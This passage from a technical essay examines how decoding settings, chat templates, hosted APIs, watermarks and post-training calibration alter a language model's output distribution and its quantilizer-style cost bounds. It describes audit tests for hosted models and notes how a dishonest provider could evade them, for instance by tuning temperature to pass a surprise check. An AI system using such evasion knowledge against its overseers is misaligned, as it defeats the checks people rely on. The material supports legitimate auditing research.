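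It is unclear how common the mismatch is. Wang and colleagues surveyed technical reports and public training recipes. Of the 55 that disclosed their sampling settings, 7 had an uncorrected mismatch in training. Another 50, including most reports on large models, did not disclose their settings. Developers also do not always choose the settings deliberately. In one widely used training library, the program leaves top-k unspecified, and the serving software fills in a value from a configuration file that comes with the model. For the Qwen3 models, that value is 20.

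Even a correct mask affects the finished model, because the update at each position directly changes the raw scores of only the kept tokens. Training neither rewards nor punishes the discarded tokens, so their scores change only through side effects on shared weights. If someone later runs the model without truncation, or at a higher temperature, it will draw tokens that reinforcement learning never tested in those contexts, and cost measurements made under the original settings do not cover the resulting answers.

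## What does a chat template change?

A chat template changes the text from which the network computes its probabilities, while decoding settings change those probabilities afterward. A language model can only continue a string, so a chat program uses the template's fixed markup to turn the whole conversation into one string.

### One exchange as the model reads it

Suppose a user asks "What is 2 + 2?" and the model answers "4". In ChatML, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the most widely used template, the full string consists of these parts in this order:

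opening marker, "system", line break, "You are a helpful assistant.", closing marker, line break, opening marker, "user", line break, "What is 2 + 2?", closing marker, line break, opening marker, "assistant", line break, "4", closing marker.

Each marker is a single token reserved for this purpose. *Breaking the Block* (2025) lists the opening marker in the Qwen models as token 151644 and the closing marker as token 151645. The role names are ordinary words, and an opening marker with its role name forms a role marker. The text after "system" is the system message, in which the developer gives instructions for the whole conversation. The program writes everything up to the line break after "assistant". The model draws only the "4" and the last closing marker. That closing marker is the end-of-turn token, and the program stops when the model draws it.

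Other developers use different markup. DeepSeek-7B-Chat, one of the five chat models in *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026), marks roles with the plain words "User:" and "Assistant:" instead of special markers. Templates can differ even within one model family. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) uses four sizes of one model with reasoning switched off. The template for the two larger sizes inserts an empty reasoning section before the answer, so the markup introducing the answer takes 14 tokens instead of 10.

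### The same weights, a different distribution

A chat template builds a string t(x) around a user's message x. The model's answer y then has probability p(y | t(x)), so a different template gives a different distribution even with the same weights. For truncation, we could calculate the density ratio from the share of probability the program kept. No such formula covers a change of template, so its effect has to be measured.

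Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, asked eight small chat models questions about themselves, with and without the chat template. With the template, 53% of answers contained a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI", and 1% described feelings or experiences. Without it, 36% contained a disclaimer and 15% described feelings or experiences. Since removing the template raised the total probability of answers describing feelings or experiences from 1% to 15%, at least one of those answers must have become at least 15 times as likely (a density ratio of 15 or more), give or take rounding and sampling error.

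Without its template, a chat model samples from a distribution that differs from both the normal chat model's and the pretrained model's. The pretrained versions of the same eight models gave disclaimers in 12% of answers and described experiences in 5.5%.

The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two coding models, warns that even a missing line break or a trailing space in the markup can significantly degrade a model after reinforcement learning, though it gives no figures. During training, the developers' program rebuilds the conversation with the production template after every generation step and checks that the result matches the stored text exactly.

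### How fine-tuning ties behaviour to the template

Supervised fine-tuning usually counts only the assistant's tokens. For an example with message x and answer y, the training program minimises

−Σ log p(yᵢ | t(x), y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer, including the end-of-turn token. The network reads the system message and the user's message, but the program doesn't train it to predict them. Every term in the sum is conditional on the template. Without the template, the model's behaviour changes only as a side effect, because the same weights serve every context.

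A new skill can depend closely on the markup, as Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) showed in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on grade-school mathematics with each of five templates and tested every model with all five. They also sent each model 400 harmful requests and counted the answers that a judge model gave the worst rating. The table shows some of the combinations. "Plain text" and "Alpaca layout" are formats without chat markers, and the safety message is a system message telling the model to be helpful and safe.

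| Template in training | Template in use | Mathematics problems solved (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | Chat markers | 20.3 | 2.8 |
| No extra training | Plain text | 15.3 | 11.8 |
| Chat markers | Chat markers | 33.4 | 11.0 |
| Chat markers | Chat markers and safety message | 30.0 | 1.1 |
| Chat markers | Plain text | 25.1 | 34.1 |
| Alpaca layout | Alpaca layout | 34.0 | 57.5 |
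| Alpaca layout | Plain text | 6.1 | 17.2 |

The model trained with the Alpaca layout solved 34.0% of the problems when prompted in that layout but only 6.1% when prompted in plain text, fewer than before the training. Harmful behaviour also depended on the layout. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend training without a safety message and adding one when the model is used. This approach kept most of the gain in mathematics and nearly all of the original safety.

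The three rows for the model trained with chat markers use the same weights, but their harm rates range from 1.1% to 34.1%. For a quantilizer with q = 0.1, the upper bound on the harm rate is ten times the base distribution's rate. That bound is 11% if the base distribution includes the safety message, 110% with the chat markers alone, and 341% in plain text. The last two bounds rule out nothing, because a harm rate can't exceed 100%.

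Training without the template can also damage what a chat model has already learned. *The Future of Facts* (2026) first trained chat models on new factual sentences without the template, and the models became much worse at following instructions. It then wrapped every sentence as a user's message.

### What a tuned model writes when the markup is incomplete

If a program gives a chat model the template only up to the point where the user's message would begin, the model writes that message itself. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used this to collect 4 million requests from two Llama 3 chat models, then had the models answer them. More than half of the larger model's requests were for information, and others were for creative writing, advice or help with mathematics. The paper reports that the method works even for models whose training loss excluded the user's tokens. It suggests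 that the network memorises the distribution of requests anyway, but does not test this.

Without a template, the output is less like a conversation. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 16 tuned models short openings with no topic, such as "Let's break this down.", and collected 16,000 continuations from each. With a template, such an opening often leads to a short question about what the user wants, but without one the models wrote at length, on subjects that varied by model family. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of cases and mathematics in 24.6%, whereas the Llama models most often wrote literary text (9.1%).

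Among these outputs, 1.9% of those from the DeepSeek models and 10.3% of those from the Qwen models fell into loops, repeating the same phrase at least five times in a row. More than 96% of the loops continued until the 4,096-token limit. Kwon and Zou sampled with top-p 0.9, and this truncation may have prolonged the loops.

### Variety and accuracy under different templates

In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether the template makes answers more alike. They ran five chat models on nine tasks at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, once with the full template and once with only the instruction. For six tasks, they drew ten answers to each of 512 prompts and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 0 means identical. For the other three, they drew 1,024 answers to a single request, such as one for a news story, and measured the spread of topics.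 Answers were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. On one story-completion task, the average distance between answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it.

They then removed the markup in stages. Replacing the special tokens with meaningless placeholders increased variety only modestly. Keeping just the words "user" and "assistant" still gave much less variety than the bare instruction. The models therefore respond to the layout of a conversation as well as to the special tokens. Raising the temperature increased variety in both formats, but by much less with the full template.

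Greater variety can simply mean more bad answers. Yun and colleagues also fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a chat template. It solved 39.4% of grade-school mathematics problems with the template and 23.9% without it, but 16.5% of programming tasks with the template and 30.5% without it. A second copy, trained and used on bare instructions, solved 43.6% of the mathematics problems, so for mathematics, using the same format as in training mattered more than having the template's markers. Post-training also reduces variety regardless of the markup.

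Newer results confirm that the effect depends on the task. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tests six open models on 200 mathematics questions each, with one worked example in the prompt, and all six did worse with their own chat template. In *CaLLM* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.21 with its own template and 0.31 with the Alpaca layout on one set of tasks. On another set, it scored 0.35 with its own template and 0.34 with Alpaca. The developer's template therefore does not reliably give the best answers.

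### The pretrained model on unfamiliar markup

A designer might want to use the pretrained model as the base distribution because it imitates human text, and ordinary human text is rarely very harmful. The designer could compare it with a chat model by giving both the same string, including the template, and dividing the probabilities, but the template's role markers may never have appeared in the pretrained model's training data.

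In the Laguna models, the vectors for the new markers started at random values, and pretraining left them unchanged. *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* (2025) reports that developers of the main open models similarly reserve special tokens before pretraining for later use. Unused tokens can also become hard for the network to tell apart. *To See the Unseen* (2026) measures the cosine similarity between token vectors, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and near 0 for unrelated ones. In the pretrained 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the average was 0.79 among 99 unused tokens and 0.06 among ordinary ones. In the 27-billion-parameter version, the averages were closer, at 0.29 and 0.01.

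Whether a chat template's markers are new to a pretrained model depends on that model's pretraining data. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) found that some special tokens expected to be untrained had appeared in pretraining, probably because code and guides on the web mention them. Some pretrained models also behave like chat models without a template. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that pretrained Qwen2.5 models answered every question they were given even when no template was used, and suspect that the pretraining data included questions joined to their answers.

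The cost bound still holds, because its proof works for any base distribution. But the reason for believing that the base's expected cost is low no longer applies, because text that follows a random vector isn't a sample of what people write. Nobody has grounds to call that text safe without measuring it.

The density ratios also become hard to interpret. If unfamiliar markup halves the probability that the pretrained model gives each token in a harmless 200-token answer, the chat model's density ratio for that answer grows by a factor of 2^200, or about 10^60. The end-of-turn token can inflate the ratio separately. Each pretraining step lowers the raw scores of all tokens except the one that comes next, so if the end-of-turn token is absent from the corpus, it ends up with almost no probability. If the chat model gives it a probability of 0.9 at the end of an answer and the pretrained model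 gives it one in a billion, that token contributes a factor of 900 million, even if both models give the visible text the same probability.

### Other ways to define the base

The simplest remedy is to give the pretrained model a plain-text prompt in a format that occurs in human text. For example, the prompt can put the question under the heading "Query", followed by the heading "Answer", and the answer is cut off where a new heading begins. The wording still matters. Liu and colleagues tested the pretrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks, and it averaged 38.2% with the bare question but 0.0% with a prompt that described a conversation in ordinary words and asked for reasoning between tags. The same prompt made pretrained Llama and DeepSeek models more likely to answer.

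A plain prompt also produces many poor answers. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, had GPT-4 rate helpfulness from 1 to 5 on 50 open-ended questions. The pretrained Llama 2 scored 3.08 with a plain prompt, and the chat version scored 4.94. To avoid poor answers, a quantilizer needs a smaller q, which loosens the cost bound. If only one answer in a hundred is useful, q must be about 0.01 for nearly all of the chosen answers to be useful.

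Examples in the prompt narrow the gap. With written instructions and three sample questions and answers, the pretrained Llama 2 scored 4.34. Lake and colleagues also tried to reproduce the chat model's own answers. On the same questions, the pretrained model's answers reached a word overlap of 0.33 with the chat model's, close to the 0.34 between the chat model's own answers. This comparison favors the pretrained model, because its prompt included a summary of the answer it was supposed to match, and the 0.33 is for the closest of five attempts, whereas the 0.34 is an average over all pairs. Word overlap also reveals little about rare outputs, where there may be a large downside. Examples don't always help. With four of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 23.8%, well below its score with the bare question.

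The base distribution also depends on who writes the examples. One example in Lake and colleagues' prompt politely declines a harmful request, which probably lowers the expected cost. If the examples come from a chat model, the base is no longer an imitation of human text alone.

Developers can also teach a pretrained model the markers and little else. The Laguna developers set each new marker's vector to the average of the vectors for the ordinary tokens that spell it, then trained only the input vectors and the output layer for 100 steps. They did this because randomly initialized marker vectors had made later training unstable in the larger model. A base model trained this way would know the markers, but training on example chats would also teach it something about how assistants answer.

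The last option is to use the fine-tuned model as the base. It knows the markers and can end its turn, so density ratios against it are meaningful. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* makes its comparison this way, giving each model the same template before and after reinforcement learning so that the markup cannot explain the difference. However, similarity to human text no longer supports the claim of low cost, so someone has to measure the fine-tuned model's cost with the exact template and system message that the finished system will use. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, a designer who measured with the safety message and then ran the model in plain text would have underestimated the harm rate by a factor of about 30.

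## What does a hosted service change, and can a user detect it?

A designer who holds a model's weights can choose the template and decoding settings and then measure the result. Most users of the strongest models cannot do this, because they send requests to a hosted service through its programming interface, or API, and get back only text. The service puts the message into its template, sometimes adds its own system message, runs the network, adjusts the probabilities and draws the tokens. It may also block the answer. Any of these steps can move the sampled distribution away from the one the caller expects.

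### Settings the caller cannot choose

Anthropic has withdrawn the decoding settings from its Claude models in stages. In 2025, it told developers moving to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set temperature or top-p, but not both. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, doesn't support temperature, top-p or top-k, as Willison noted in *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the company removed all three parameters from its Python library in August, and since October a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 that sets any of them can fail with an error. A request to that model can also fail if it includes a prefill, in which the caller writes the beginning of the answer and the model continues it.

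Plain sampling and best-of-n still work under these rules, but the base distribution has to be whatever the provider's default sampler produces. The power samplers described earlier need more access to the model. Karan and Du's program rewrites an answer from a random point in the middle, so it has to give the model an unfinished answer to continue, and a ban on prefill prevents that.

OpenRouter (2026), which passes requests on to many providers, states in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.7 that temperature, top-p and top-k "will be ignored". A caller who asks for temperature 0.2 there gets an ordinary answer and no warning, whereas with an error message the caller would at least know that the setting had no effect.

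In other cases the service accepts the requested temperature but uses a different one. In the model card for V3-0324, an open-weight model from 2025, DeepSeek explains that many callers leave the API temperature at its default of 1.0, so the service converts 1.0 to a model temperature of 0.3. If two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1, the second comes up once in ten draws at that temperature and about once in 1,500 at 0.3. Someone who runs the downloaded weights at temperature 1.0 is therefore studying a different distribution from someone who requests 1.0 from the API.

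Recent Claude models also write reasoning before they answer. On Claude Opus 5.5, callers cannot turn this off, and by default the API returns the reasoning blocks empty, according to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*. If z stands for the reasoning, the probability of a visible answer y to a request x is

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over every reasoning text the model might write. Nobody can compute that sum, so the only way to estimate an answer's probability is to draw many times. The default depth of reasoning has changed too, from high on Claude Opus 5 to medium on Opus 5.5. A program that leaves the setting out gets a different default when it switches models.

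A hosted service may also run safety classifiers, separate programs that can decline a request. The caller may have a second model answer the declined requests. The sampled distribution is then a mixture of the two models' distributions, and its density ratio against the first model's has no useful upper limit. Suppose the classifiers decline a certain request 1% of the time, and the second model then gives some answer with probability 0.1. If the first model gives that answer once in a billion draws, the combined system gives it about a million times as often.

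Many companies may host the same open-weight model, each in its own way. An endpoint is one provider's address for one model. *API-TAIL* (2026), an audit method from TokenRhythm Technologies, sorted the endpoints it studied into 26 plain ones and 10 special ones, which used weights compressed to about 4 bits, added their own system message or ignored the requested temperature. An earlier study by the same team found that a model developer's own endpoint applied a presence penalty of about 1.5.

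A presence penalty subtracts a fixed number c from the raw score of every token that has already appeared in the answer. At temperature 1, this multiplies the token's weight by e^(−c), or 0.22 when c is 1.5, before the probabilities are rescaled. The weights still sum to at least e^(−c), so rescaling can raise a token's probability by a factor of at most e^c, which is 4.5 here. That is a modest increase for a single token, but the penalty favours tokens the answer has not yet used, however rare they are, whereas a low temperature always favours the top token most.

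### Watermarks replace the source of randomness

Since August 2026, EU law has required AI providers to mark generated text. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes the company's method as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed and Google already used in its Gemini chatbot. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, set out the procedure for each token:

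1. The program computes a seed from a secret key and the last few tokens of the text, four in the paper's experiments. The same key and the same four tokens always give the same seed.
2. From the seed, it gives every token in the vocabulary a string of m random bits, each 0 or 1.
3. It draws 2^m candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, after any temperature and truncation, and pairs them off. The same token can be drawn more than once.
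4. In each pair, the token with the higher first bit wins, and chance decides ties. The winners meet in new pairs, where the second bit decides, and so on until one token remains and joins the text.

A detector with the key but no access to the model can recompute the bits and check whether the text's tokens have more ones than chance would produce.

Dathathri and colleagues prove that a tournament of pairs leaves each token's probability unchanged on average over the seeds. In one round, two draws are both token v with probability p(v)², and exactly one of them is v with probability 2p(v)(1 − p(v)). In the second case v wins half the time, because the bits are as likely to favour it as its rival. The total probability that v wins is p(v)² + p(v)(1 − p(v)), which equals p(v). The result fails with three competitors in a match. If two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, one round of three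 raises the second to about 0.118, because a token that appears once among the three can still beat two copies of its rival. Dathathri and colleagues offer larger matches as an option that makes the watermark easier to detect but somewhat reduces quality.

A deployed service, however, does not average over keys. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have probability 0.5, and for the current seed only "overcast" has the bit 1. "Overcast" then wins every match between the two, so one round raises its probability to 0.75. For any one seed, the tournament is a best-of-n selection with a meaningless secret score, and it can make a token up to 2^m times as likely. Because the bits are unrelated to harm, these changes should roughly cancel over many different contexts, but they may not in a single context that a caller uses repeatedly.

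A four-token sequence that appears twice in an answer would produce the same seed both times, which could push the text into a loop. The program therefore records which sequences it has used and samples normally when one recurs. If it keeps this record for a single answer, every complete answer has its original probability when averaged over keys. If it keeps the record across K answers, the same holds for the joint probability of all K. Dathathri and colleagues used K = 1 for most experiments and note that a larger K makes the watermark harder to detect and the computation more complex.

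### Are repeated draws still independent?

With K = 1, there is no such guarantee that answers are independent. Best-of-n sends one prompt n times, so each answer follows the same four tokens and starts with the same seed. In the "overcast" example, two independent draws would agree half the time. Two draws that share a seed agree 56% of the time under a one-round tournament. The same arithmetic gives about 97% for the 30 rounds that most of the paper's experiments used. In a template such as ChatML, the last four tokens before any answer are the same markup. If the program counts markup as context, even answers to different questions share their first seed.

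The best-of-n bound still holds, because the chance of returning a text y, averaged over keys, is at most n·b(y) even when the draws are not independent. But selecting among the draws helps less. With the four replies to a complaint, best-of-4 raised the expected score from 3.5 to 6.6, but four identical draws would leave it at 3.5. With real answers, the expected score would fall somewhere in between, since the draws can diverge wherever the key does not fully determine the next token.

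Published evidence on quality does not settle how large the loss is. In a live test on about 20 million Gemini responses, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with and without the watermark differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, which is within chance. Those ratings concern single answers, however, and Dathathri and colleagues report somewhat less variety between responses to the same prompt. The question is open for Claude because Anthropic has not published its exact settings, as Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work* points out. On some older models that still accept decoding settings, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, a non-default value may leave the text without a reliable watermark, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Changing the temperature on those models may therefore also change the source of randomness.

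### Numerical differences

Even with identical weights and settings, two runs may not compute identical probabilities. Computers round after every operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. In a language model, the order depends partly on how many requests the server batches together, which changes with traffic. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one prompt 1,000 times through a large Qwen model with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers instead of one. Code that keeps the order of operations constant can remove this variation, but only as long as the hardware and software stay the same.

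If rounding shifts every raw score by at most ε, each token's probability at temperature 1 changes by a factor of at most e^(2ε). For ε = 0.01, the probability of a 1,000-token answer can change by a factor of at most e^20, or about 500 million. A change that large would require every error to push in the same direction. If the errors are independent and change each token's log probability by about 0.01, the answer's probability typically changes by a factor of about 1.4.

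Karvonen and colleagues measured such differences by holding the randomness fixed. Many serving programs draw a token by adding a random number, scaled by the temperature, to each raw score and picking the highest sum. A provider and a checker with the same seed add the same random numbers, so they should pick the same token unless their raw scores or settings differ. In these experiments they agreed on more than 98% of tokens. Where they disagree, the margin is the checker's sum for its own choice minus its sum for the provider's token. The table gives the average margin for several changes, leaving out tokens that the checker's truncation forbids. The checker used the serving program vLLM on H200 chips with 16-bit weights, temperature 1 and top-p 0.95.

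| What differed at the provider | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| A100 chip | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| HuggingFace software instead of vLLM | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Stored attention values cut to 8 bits | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Weights cut to 4 bits | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Top-p 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Different random seed | 0.27 | 0.51 |

Running the unaltered Qwen model on different software changed its output more than reducing its weights to 4 bits did. That model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, so a small rounding difference can change which parts process a token. Reinforcement learning often samples answers with serving software and computes the update with separate training software. Numerical differences between the two create the same kind of mismatch as truncated sampling.

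Bugs can distort a model's output more than rounding does. In 2025 an error in Anthropic's service systematically kept it from drawing the most likely tokens, and some English prompts got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. Karvonen and colleagues report that the fault went undetected for weeks. If the top token has probability m and the program skips it, every other token becomes 1/(1 − m) times as likely. This factor is 100 at m = 0.99 and grows without limit as m approaches 1.

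### Tests that compare samples

A user who suspects a change can compare the service's answers with those of a trusted copy. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) turned this into a statistical test. It counts the character or token replacements needed to turn one answer into another, and reports a difference if answers from the two sources are significantly further apart than answers from the same source. A 2025 successor, the rank-based uniformity test, draws one answer per prompt from the service and about 100 from a local copy of the model. If the two distributions match, the service's answer is equally likely to fall at any rank among the local ones. Karvonen and colleagues reported that this test could not reliably tell 8-bit weights from the originals.

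Both tests have trouble with the ordinary variation among honest hosts. *API-TAIL* studies hosts that secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. It sets the alarm threshold high enough that hosts with unusual temperatures, penalties or system messages still pass. With that threshold and 200 requests, neither older test ever detected a host that replaced 10% of its answers.

*API-TAIL* instead scores each answer under the advertised model. The surprise of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability. If sᵢ is the surprise of the i-th token, and Hᵢ and σᵢ² are the mean and variance of the surprise when the model draws that token itself, the score is

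z = Σ (sᵢ − Hᵢ) / √(Σ σᵢ²).

The program looks for the single temperature at which the scores of all the answers sum to roughly zero. This corrects for most changes that affect every answer alike. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. On the 26 plain endpoints, it raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, it detected the substitute at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, for less than 16 cents in API charges. When the substitute for Qwen3.8-27B was the previous release of the same model, the test with default settings and longer answers detected it 69% of the time from one provider and never from the developer's own platform. Detection therefore depends on how a provider runs the substitute as well as on which model it is.

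For a cost bound, the larger problem is that this test deliberately ignores temperature changes. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) does the same, on the grounds that such changes earn a dishonest reseller nothing. *KBF* (2026) is also designed to be robust to deployment changes. It uses questions near the edge of a model's knowledge that the official service answers consistently and, where possible, a cheaper model answers differently. On 16 endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. These are good results for customers who want the model they paid for, but a service could pass while sampling at a third of the requested temperature.

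Two other 2026 methods compare answer frequencies directly, so they can in principle detect a change in decoding. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) runs a chi-square test on the answers to each of many short prompts and combines the results. Combining them matters when a reseller recognises some of the test prompts and answers those honestly. *AgentProv* (2026) gives the model a choice of software tools and measures how much two providers differ in how often the model picks each one.

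### Checking the draw itself

The shared-seed method of Karvonen and colleagues is stricter because it checks individual tokens instead of overall frequencies. On the Qwen mixture-of-experts model, 300 tokens were enough to separate 4-bit from 16-bit weights almost perfectly. A change of temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was harder to detect. When the honest runs included different chips, the average margin could not reliably detect the change even after 10,000 tokens, although the average surprise of the tokens did. With matching chips and software, a few thousand tokens were enough. However, a provider with compressed weights can easily pass a test of average surprise by tuning the temperature until the average looks right, whereas the shared-seed test still detected the compression.

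The method needs the weights, the provider's sampling code and a shared seed, so outsiders cannot use it to check closed models such as Claude and Gemini. In one variant, the provider sends compressed copies of the network's internal values. This variant detects 4-bit weights within two tokens, but it verifies only that the network processed the text, not that the text was sampled fairly from the network's distribution.

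| Test | What the user needs | Does a changed temperature count as a fault? |
|---|---|---|
| *Model Equality Testing* | Answers from the service and from a trusted copy | Yes |
| *API-TAIL* | The weights and about 200 answers | No |
| *KBF* | Access to the developer's official service | No, by design |
| *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* | Answers from a reference service | Yes |
| *AgentProv* | Tool choices from a reference provider | Yes, if it shifts the choices |
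| Karvonen and colleagues, shared seed | The weights, the sampling code and the seed | Yes |
| Karvonen and colleagues, internal values | The weights and the provider's cooperation | No |

The shared-seed test doesn't need a seed at temperature 0. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this to check five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B, with 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 tokens each. Groq's output was close to the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit weights it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with an older system message, which probably explains much of their difference. The audit provides little evidence about how these providers sample at other temperatures, and a dishonest provider could serve the correct model only at temperature 0.

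All the tests that rely on samples are worst at detecting changes in rare outputs, but a cost bound depends on the largest density ratio, which may belong to an output that hardly ever occurs. Suppose a change in the service raises the probability of one harmful answer from one in a billion to one in 10,000 and affects nothing else. A user who audits the service with 200 requests would miss that answer 98% of the time. The user would need about 30,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

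## Are the model's probabilities still calibrated after post-training?

Post-training may change what a model's probabilities estimate, even when a service samples exactly as advertised. When a pretrained model gives answers a probability of 0.7, about 70% of them are usually right. After preference training or reinforcement learning, the probability often no longer matches how often the answers are right, and it also no longer estimates how often people would write a given answer.

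### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers to which it gives probability 0.7 are correct, and likewise for every other probability. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the standard formula. Sort N answers into bins by confidence, and compute

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

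where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, and the other two terms are that bin's share of correct answers and its average confidence.

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how answers are grouped into bins. Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers a confidence of 0.9, and four of them are right. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.5, and three are right. If each group is its own bin, the first is overconfident by 0.1 and the second is underconfident by 0.1, so the ECE is 0.1. If all ten answers share one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so the ECE is zero. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, always use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions.

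A low ECE does not make the confidence useful. A model that gave all ten answers 0.7 would have an ECE of zero in any binning, but nobody could use its confidence to find the three wrong answers. The AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. The constant model has an AUROC of 0.5, and the original model has 0.62.

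### Token probabilities, answer frequencies and stated confidence

People use "the model's confidence" for three different quantities:

- **Next-token probability.** If a question has lettered options, the probability of the token "B" is the probability of that answer.
- **Answer frequency.** "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different texts with one meaning. The probability of the meaning is the sum over all its wordings, which one can estimate by drawing many answers and counting.
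- **Stated confidence.** The model may write "I'm 90% sure". Those words are themselves sampled tokens, and nothing in the decoding ties the number to how often the model gives the answer.

A cost bound concerns how often a system produces an output, so it depends directly on token probabilities and answer frequencies. The confidence a model states in words can differ from both. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that tuned models used confident phrases more often than hedges even at the maximum temperature. An open reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences, gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with a confident phrase 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. Training on such scores would discourage hedging whether or not the model was likely to be right.

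### The first measurements

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested pretrained models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tasks, and calibration generally improved with model size and with examples in the prompt. But calibration also depended on the question format. When the last option was replaced with "none of the above", the largest model chose it too rarely, and its accuracy and calibration got worse.

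Kadavath and colleagues also tested a model tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that human judges would prefer. The model looked very poorly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. At that temperature, a 99% preference for one of two options becomes 86%. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways a temperature change could not undo.

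OpenAI published a similar comparison for GPT-4 in 2023. On a set of four-option exam questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the charts. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) later found poor calibration after preference training across different models and methods.

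### Which models are calibrated over meanings

The answer to an open question, unlike a lettered option, can be worded in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. They used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was correct. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models of 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions.

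Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. Small models did as well as large ones. Many tuned models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. One comparison used three versions of a Mistral model: the pretrained model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one that then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated and the other two were better calibrated, so in these models calibration worsened with preference training, not with supervised fine-tuning.

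Writing out reasoning also made calibration worse, even in pretrained models. These models became underconfident on mathematics problems. On the easier set, the most common final answer was almost always right but appeared in far fewer than 100% of the samples.

The conversation format also contributes to overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the markup presents it as their own output than when the user supplies the same answer.

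### Why log loss calibrates and a reward for the best answer does not

Pretraining minimises log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the corpus contains many questions that the model cannot tell apart, and the recorded answer is A in 70% of them and B in the rest. If the model gives A probability x, its average loss is

−0.7 · log x − 0.3 · log(1 − x),

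which is lowest at x = 0.7. Now replace the loss with a reward of 1 for matching the recorded answer and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.7x + 0.3(1 − x), or 0.3 + 0.4x, which is highest at x = 1. The best policy always answers A. As *SanSi* (2026) puts it, this reward trains the answer and not the probability.

Kalai and colleagues extend the first half of the argument to whole texts. They take the set of texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply those texts' probabilities by a factor s, and rescale all probabilities to sum to one. At s = 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to s is the model's total probability for the set minus the set's true frequency. If the model gives the set a total probability of 0.7 but the true frequency is 0.6, reducing s slightly below 1 lowers the loss. Training that reaches a minimum of the loss should therefore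 leave no such gap, provided the network can represent the adjustment.

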